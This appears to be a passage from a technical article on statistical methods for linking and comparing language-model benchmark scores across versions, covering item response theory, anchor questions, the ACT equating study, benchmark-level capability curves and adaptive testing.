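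*λ_A* = √(*r_AB* · *r_AC* / *r_BC*)

If the third form has a loading of 0.8, the correlations are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.72, and the formula gives 0.6 for form A. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.05 to 0.85, so a correction based on so few models could do more harm than the artefact.

### Linking through questions

Item response theory builds the slopes into the estimate of ability. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as

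*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is the question's slope and *b* now stands for its difficulty, the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. A correct answer to a steep question raises the estimated ability more than a correct answer to a flat one. If the model fits and the form is long enough, an unchanged model gets about the same estimate on both forms, with a larger standard error on the weaker one.

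This scale has no natural zero or unit. If we multiply all abilities and difficulties by *K*, add *L* to them and divide all slopes by *K*, every predicted probability stays the same. Software often sets the mean ability of the group being analyzed to zero and the standard deviation to one, so separate fits to two groups of models produce two different scales.

Anchor questions reveal how the scales are related because the same questions have difficulties on both. The *mean–sigma method* chooses *K* and *L* so that the anchors' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation after conversion:

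*K* = *S*(*b*_old) / *S*(*b*_new)

*L* = *M*(*b*_old) − *K* · *M*(*b*_new)

Suppose the anchors have a mean difficulty of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale, and −0.5 and 0.8 on the new one. They look easier on the new scale because the new group of models is stronger. These values give *K* = 1.25 and *L* = 0.825, so an ability of 0.9 on the new scale corresponds to 1.95 on the old one.

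The result depends on which questions serve as anchors. Some will have become relatively easier and others harder, perhaps because their position or the software has changed. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, ten anchors give a *linking error* of about 0.095. This error shifts the scores of all models on the new form by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking there, but it distorts every comparison with the old form. Adding questions that aren't anchors doesn't reduce it. Over a chain of four such links, the error doubles to about 0.19.

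Leaked anchors cause a systematic error. If training on them makes all the anchors look half a unit easier for the new models, the link raises every new model's ability by half a unit. The new questions then seem harder than they are, and the leak creates a false gain even on questions nobody has seen.

A question with almost no slope is also a poor anchor. Calculating its difficulty involves dividing by the slope, so a tiny error in the slope can change the difficulty enormously. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimated a slope of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) cites an analysis of 29 language datasets that found that several widely used benchmarks contain questions that do little to separate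 models.

Takayama and Shimizu connected two public collections of MMLU results using 22 models that appeared in both. The Open LLM Leaderboard had another 6,465 models, and HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, had another 57. The leaderboard data gave the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, while HELM recorded only whether its answer was right. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option scores 0.6 in the leaderboard data and normally 1 in HELM.

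The HELM results tended to give the 22 shared models higher abilities than the leaderboard results did. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the leaderboard answer, leaderboard accuracy came much closer to HELM accuracy, so the scoring rule explains much of the shift. The differences still varied in size and direction between models and subjects. A joint scale probably overstates the abilities of the 57 HELM-only models, and this bias could not have been detected without the shared models.

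### A link that was worse than none

Kolen and Harris tested whether the ACT could convert scores on a new form before anyone had taken it. The ACT would try out new questions alongside an existing form, estimate each question's difficulty and slope, and compute the conversion from those estimates. Benchmark makers might likewise want to use pilot runs to link a new version to an earlier one.

The try-out questions came in separate 20-question units at the end of the session, and about 200 people answered each one. Some of these questions later appeared in two 40-question ACT forms, E and F. Kolen and Harris converted scores on both forms to the scale of form A, once using the try-out data and once using data from random groups who took the finished forms. They used the random-groups results as the standard.

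For both E and F, the item response theory conversion from the try-out data was further from the standard than making no conversion and treating each score as the same score on A. Equipercentile equating from the try-out data did somewhat better, but still poorly. The two random-groups conversions, one by each method, agreed closely.

The questions had seemed harder in the try-out than in the finished forms. Kolen and Harris suspected that test-takers were tired or poorly motivated by the end of the session. They also thought that small samples, differences between the groups and a test that measured more than one ability could have worsened the results of the item response method in particular. The try-out had left out 3 of the 40 questions on form E and 10 of the 40 on form F, so they had to use data from the finished forms for those questions. This should have made the link look better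 than it would in practice.

Leaving scores unconverted compared well with converting them because the ACT builds its forms to be alike. Where random groups took two of the earlier forms together, the mean scores differed by at most 1.2 points out of 40. Benchmark versions usually differ much more, so an imperfect conversion may still be better than none. But a pilot run with different prompts, tools or time limits could mislead in the same way the try-out units did.

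### A curve for every benchmark

Many benchmarks publish only overall scores, which rules out linking by question. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fit one curve to each benchmark as a whole:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the two-parameter curve again, with *C* for the model's capability, *D* for the difficulty of the whole benchmark and *α* for its slope.

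Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, so the old and new versions can be treated as separate benchmarks. Models with scores on both versions link them directly, and other benchmarks can link them indirectly. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 have estimated capabilities of 1.60 and 2.65. On a hypothetical version with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 2, they would score 27% and 75%. On a new version with the same difficulty but a slope of 4, they would score 12% and 90%. The gap between their scores would grow from 48 to 78 points, but the gap in estimated capability would stay at 1.05.

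Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large parameter values. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

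The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to continuously updated data and reports the results on a different numerical scale. Because each fit estimates all the parameters together, new data can change the scores of old models.

As one check, Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones. The average *R*², the share of variance explained, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had fitted the curves to these same actual scores, so the check doesn't show how well the method predicts new ones.

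They also compared capability with METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Capabilities and horizons both rise with a model's release date, so almost any measure of progress would correlate with METR's. The advantage over single benchmarks is better evidence than the correlation itself, but it is stronger support for combining many benchmarks than for the curves being right.

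Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested a similar method on 5,371 developer-reported scores, which cover 10.3% of the possible pairings of 354 model configurations with 148 benchmarks. They held back whole families of related benchmarks and checked how well a ranking based on the rest agreed with them. In the stricter of two comparisons, using the full collection instead of ten selected benchmarks raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839.

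Simpler methods did about as well. An average of standardised scores reached 0.827 on the full collection, and a straight-line model with its own slope for each benchmark reached 0.849. If the aim is only to rank models, curves may add little. They matter more for measuring distances between models when some benchmarks have floors or ceilings.

Successive versions of one benchmark can also have too much influence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two would give it about twice the weight. Lin and Lin tested this by adding copies of existing benchmarks. When all benchmarks had equal weight, adding complete copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places. When Lin and Lin gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63.

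That remedy can give a skill too little weight for models that were tested on only some of the versions. Suppose four versions each get a quarter of the normal weight. The skill they measure then gets its full weight for a model with scores on all four, but only a quarter for a model with one score. Lin and Lin avoided this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had been tested on.

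### Do benchmarks measure one ability?

The curves are based on the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but treat it as a useful simplification. Their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. A new benchmark version with more coding tasks would therefore favour Claude even after linking.

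Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the assumption more directly with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they analysed 48. For pairs of benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them with two fits. One fit used a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate estimate for each benchmark. They measured each fit's accuracy as the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

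| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in accuracy from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Capability, same concept | 0.012 |
| Safety, same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Estimating separate abilities for two capability benchmarks hardly helps, even when one is meant to measure reasoning and the other knowledge, which supports placing them on a common scale. Separate abilities help most when one test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and the other measures whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do badly on the other, so averaging the two on one scale would hide whether a model is cautious or permissive.

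The fits assume that all questions have the same slope. If two benchmarks measured one ability with different slopes, separate abilities could fit better simply because each set can have its own spread, so the gains in the table may overstate how many abilities there are. Still, an average gain of 0.011 doesn't rule out differences that matter between two close competitors.

Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format made model rankings more similar, and this effect was about twice as large as that of sharing a concept. Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks graded by a language model. If a new version replaces exact matching with a language model judge, the two versions may no longer measure the same thing closely enough to link their scores.

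Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried estimating a single ability across six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. For their purposes, both this and a statistical model with several abilities at once worked less well than estimating a separate ability for each benchmark. A single ability may be good enough for following progress over years, but linking two versions of one benchmark benefits more from a narrower scale.

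### Do questions behave the same for every model?

Anchor questions work only if models of equal ability are equally likely to answer them correctly. Psychometricians call it *differential item functioning* when one group does better or worse on a question than its ability predicts.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on each question, after allowing for differences in ability along several dimensions. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions on which the families differed least. They used models from half of the owners to choose these questions, then ranked the other owners' models on them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random question sets of the same size, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

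The table shows how often two models from different families changed places if their full scores had been within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Questions with small family differences | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. Only models with close scores were likely to switch order. Some of the extra reversals were between models of the same family, so family differences don't explain all of them. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks either. Replacing half the questions in a new version can therefore reverse a narrow lead, even if the new questions have the same difficulty and cover the same subjects.

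Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied questions that change only by translation. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages to 103 models. They estimated difficulty and slope separately in each language and measured how closely the estimates agreed on a scale from 0 to 1.

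For the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for slope. For the MMLU questions, it ranged by subject from 0.42 to 0.64 for difficulty and from 0.13 to 0.32 for slope. Slopes are harder to estimate, which could explain part of the gap. But when Dhar and colleagues split the models in half, the two halves agreed well within each language, so most of the disagreement between languages seems real.

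Reusing old slopes for reworded questions without checking them therefore looks unsafe. Maintainers could copy a check from Dhar and colleagues, who used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors, aligned each language with English, and tested every other question for a shift. The instability came from particular questions, which a maintainer could drop or treat as new.

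### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test gives each model different questions, so comparisons depend entirely on the question parameters. The test starts with a rough estimate of ability, picks a question that is informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. In the two-parameter item response model, a question's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is its slope and *P* is the tested model's chance of solving it. With a slope of 2, a question provides 1.0 units of information if that chance is 50% and 0.19 if it is 95%.

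Hofmann and colleagues estimated question parameters from 102 models and used them to track six other models during training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for an existing method. Against another method with 143 questions, the adaptive test's error was only slightly lower, at 8.6 places compared with 8.7.

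In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, a study of more than 3,000 models, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided each benchmark's questions into subsets and fitted each subset separately. They then placed the results on one scale with the mean–sigma method, using the models that had taken every subset. On HellaSwag, 41 of 5,600 questions were enough to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.16, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3.

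Li and colleagues also checked whether the parameters remain valid for new models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the average error at the strictest precision setting was 0.084 for a random sample of models, and 0.091 for the Mixtral family when they left that family out of the calibration. But when they calibrated the questions on 2,998 models from before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the error rose to 0.126.

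Changed parameters may not be the only cause, because later models are probably also stronger, and strong models are harder to measure with easy questions. The check could also miss some changes, because it compares the short test with an estimate from all the questions. If both use the same outdated parameters, an error they share won't show.

### When slopes drift between generations

A change in slope between generations can bend a trend. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3 for older models, but a slope of only 2 for newer ones, perhaps because the questions that remain unsolved have faulty keys. New models with capabilities of 2.5 and 3.0 then score 73% and 88%. The old curve converts those scores to 2.33 and 2.67, so a real gain of 0.5 looks like 0.33. In general,

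apparent gain = (true slope / assumed slope) × real gain

If the slope had risen to 4 instead, the same gain would look like 0.67, and progress would seem to speed up even though its pace was constant.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Slope drift alone could produce this break only if scores on most benchmarks responded almost twice as steeply to capability in the later period. That seems unlikely, and METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. A smaller drift could still account for part of the acceleration. Their method of finding breaks also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

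The newest benchmarks are the least certain part of the scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve, where they give little information about its position. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. That would tend to inflate the capability estimates of the first models to score well on them, which are usually the frontier models.

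More models reduce these uncertainties, but slowly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the errors in question parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors takes four times as many models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues for using small groups of models to estimate question difficulties. It estimates them from 12 models, then repeats the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties correlate with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average. However, each new fit uses 11 of the same 12 models, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. A different 12 models could give quite different difficulties, and the test doesn't cover slopes.

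When linear equating uses *n* shared models whose scores on the two forms correlate at *r*, the relative standard error of the multiplier is roughly √[(1 − *r*²)/(*n* − 1)]. The table assumes *r* = 0.9, and its last column shows the resulting error for a new model three standard deviations above the mean of the shared models.

| Shared models | Error in the multiplier | Error for the new model, in standard deviations |
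|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.65 |
| 22 | 10% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.13 |

The linking error grows as a model's score gets further from the scores of the shared models. New frontier models are usually the furthest away, because the shared models must be old enough to have been tested on the previous version. Adding a few recent, high-scoring models to the shared set therefore improves the link more than adding the same number of average ones.
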